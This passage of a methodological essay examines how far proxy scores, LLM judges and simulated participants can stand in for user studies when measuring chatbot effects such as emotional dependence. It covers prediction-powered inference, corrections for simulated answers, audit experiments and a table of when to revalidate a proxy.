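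With unlimited proxy scores, the average in the large sample has no sampling error. For *n* participants, the variance of the corrected estimate is then

(outcome variance + λ² × score variance − 2 × λ × covariance) ÷ *n*.

This is smallest when λ equals the covariance divided by the score variance, which is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of the outcome from the score. Putting that value into the formula gives

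outcome variance × (1 − r²) ÷ *n*,

where r is the correlation between people's scores and their outcomes. The number of participants needed for a given precision therefore falls by r²:

| Correlation between score and outcome | Reduction in participants | Participants needed instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 910 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 750 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 510 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 190 |

With only ten scored people for each participant, the saving is ten elevenths of the figure in the table. To estimate a treatment effect, the researcher corrects the average for each version separately and subtracts one corrected average from the other.

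Gains in practice have been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and others that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The result was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions. By the formula above, a correlation of about 0.35 would produce a gain of that size. In another study, which used two large social surveys, the gain was at most 14 percent. Better models may predict people more accurately, but only up to a limit, because people often answer the same question differently on different occasions.

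### The data this requires

The correlation in the table is measured across individuals who use the same version. A proxy that ranks versions perfectly would not reduce the number of participants needed if it couldn't predict which users become dependent. The researcher therefore has to score participants' own conversations or have a language model predict each participant's answers from their background.

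The large and small samples must come from the same population and the same version of the AI system. Neither can have been used to train the predictor. After release, a developer may have millions of suitable conversations. Before release, real conversations with the new version are scarce, and collecting a month of them costs nearly as much as running the user study. Simulated answers are cheaper, but the simulated participants must have the same mix of backgrounds as the real ones.

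The researcher also has to measure outcomes for a random sample of that population. This is a problem for surveys that users choose to answer and for trials with many dropouts, such as the MIT and OpenAI trial. If contented users stopped taking part, the correction would not make up for their missing outcomes.

Ji and colleagues make the method more efficient by recalibrating the proxy first. Suppose a judge overestimates dependence among older users and underestimates it among younger ones. The researcher uses the small group to estimate the average outcome for each combination of score and age, then uses these estimates in place of the raw scores. With enough data, the result is at least as precise as an estimate that ignores the proxy, even if the recalibration is imperfect.

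Prediction-powered inference protects against a broken proxy because it requires outcomes from the new version itself. If training has left the proxy unable to predict those outcomes, the best λ is close to zero and the researcher is left with an ordinary small user study. The proxy no longer reduces the amount of human data needed, but the estimate isn't biased. Hullman and colleagues also object that by the time researchers have enough human data to estimate the proxy's errors well, they may have enough to answer the question without the proxy.

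### Correcting simulated participants

Using simulated answers without a correction is much riskier, even if they look accurate. Suppose that simulated users overstate dependence by 2 points with a warm chatbot and understate it by 2 points with a cold one. Their average error is zero, but they overstate the effect of warmth by 4 points. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and others in which a language model's labels were right 90 percent of the time, but an analysis based on them was off by about 30 percent. Its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

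Persson and colleagues study how to correct simulated answers without collecting new human outcomes. The researcher uses an earlier experiment to learn what human outcome to expect for each combination of simulated answer and user background, then applies this rule to the simulated answers in a new experiment. In their test on the Upworthy headlines, the raw simulated answers recovered only 39 percent of the effect on people, and a flexible correction recovered the rest.

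The correction requires two assumptions. The first is unit-level surrogacy, meaning that the new version affects people only in ways that the simulated answer and their background capture. Averaging several simulated answers for each person can make this assumption more plausible by reducing random variation. The second is that the rule learned from the old experiment still holds in the new one, which is the transfer problem again. Past experiments can cast doubt on these assumptions but can't show that they hold for a new kind of change. Persson and colleagues describe tests on language models as "correct only by assumption" and tests on people as "correct by design", and note that the assumptions are hardest to defend where simulation would be most useful.

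### Audit experiments

A developer who releases some changes based only on their proxy scores stops learning what those changes do to users. To address this, Schultzberg proposes the *audit experiment*, in which the developer tests a random share of these changes on users anyway. If staff instead audited only the changes that worried them, the results would not represent the rest.

Schultzberg simulated what happens when changes start to exploit the test. In each round, the developer considered 150 changes and used the rule to decide whether to ship each one, run an experiment on it or drop it. From the seventh round onwards, once a change's true effect on the score reached 2 points, each further point made the expected outcome slightly worse. The developer still shipped about 19 changes per round without an experiment, and 31 percent of these failed to help customers or harmed them, although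 the rule was supposed to keep that figure to 10 percent.

The developer still ran experiments on changes with middling scores, but a statistical monitor based on those experiments detected the problem in only 1.7 percent of simulations, because the damage was concentrated among changes with high scores. When the developer audited 40 percent of the changes it would have shipped on scores alone, the same monitor detected the problem in 96 percent of simulations, typically after three or four rounds. The problem was invented, so these figures illustrate how well audits work but are not evidence of how often developers need them.

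In Schultzberg's example, audits can test the prediction that shipped changes should raise the share of problems that stay resolved by 0.38 points on average. A single audit is too noisy to check this, but the average of eight would have a standard error of roughly 0.13 points, small enough to distinguish a true average of zero from the predicted 0.38. A developer who ships few changes has to audit a larger share of them to collect enough results. Schultzberg leaves the best audit rate open.

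An audit need not delay a release, because the developer can give the new version to most users and keep a small random group on the old one. To measure emotional dependence, the developer would have to keep that group on the old version for weeks and get enough people in both groups to answer questionnaires.

Without audits, even revalidating the proxy later may go wrong. If the developer has experimental results only for changes that passed an earlier screening test, the noise correction can fail badly. In one of Schultzberg's examples, screened data gave an estimated R² of 1, which would mean a perfect proxy, when the true value was 0.6.

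### When to revalidate

The checks that a developer needs depend on what has changed:

| What has changed | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| The judge or its instructions | Rescore old conversations and have people label a new sample |
| The shares of groups already studied | Reweight the effects for each group |
| A new group of users, language or topic | Measure the proxy and the outcome in that setting |
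| A new base model or kind of feature | Run user studies on several changes of that kind |
| The test has become a training target | Write new test conversations and run a user study on the trained model |
| Audits fall short of the prediction | Go back to testing every change of that kind on users |

The first two checks are cheap, and the other four require new outcomes from people. Deciding whether a change is of a new kind often takes judgement, and a mistake can raise the failure rate of decisions to ship. Schultzberg simulated two kinds of change, one with an R² of 0.72 and the other with 0.02. Under a rule fitted to both together, about 10 percent of the second kind shipped, and the rule's failure rate for that kind was 10.6 percent instead of the intended 5. A rule fitted to the second kind alone would have sent every change to an experiment. To detect this problem, developers can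 check whether the slope is the same for each kind of change and whether the fitted line predicts the outcomes of past changes left out of the fit.

### Matching the evidence to the use

A proxy needs less evidence when its mistakes do little harm. If it leads a developer to study the wrong feature, the developer wastes one user study, which will reveal the mistake. Hullman and colleagues accordingly treat simulated participants as more suitable for exploring ideas than for confirming them.

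Simulated participants require some care even when used only for exploration. In an analysis by Cui and others of 156 published experiments, they reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, depending on the model, but also showed significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none. Suppose that 10 of 100 proposed changes to a chatbot would reduce dependence in real users. At those rates, the simulation would show an effect for about 8 of the 10 and 75 of the other 90. Roughly one in ten of the changes selected this way would work, which is no better than choosing at random.

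The sizes of simulated effects are more useful than their statistical significance. In two large sets of experiments, they correlated with the sizes of human effects at roughly 0.5 and 0.85, but were too large on average. A developer could reasonably start with the ten changes that have the largest simulated effects. The ranking will be least reliable for small effects. In another set of simulations, the model predicted the right direction for 10 of 12 effects, and both mistakes were on smaller effects.

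Using a proxy in place of a user study before release needs much stronger evidence, because a mistake would affect every user and no later study would catch it. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want ImpactBench to help developers anticipate effects on people. The agreement between its judge and experts supports using it to find conversations worth reading and behaviours worth studying. But nobody has compared its scores with users' outcomes, so the evidence doesn't support skipping a user study.

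Audits can justify relying on a proxy for small revisions to a chatbot that researchers have already tested on similar users. Audits are a poor substitute for a user study before a first release to teenagers, because some of them could become dependent on the chatbot before the first audit results arrive.
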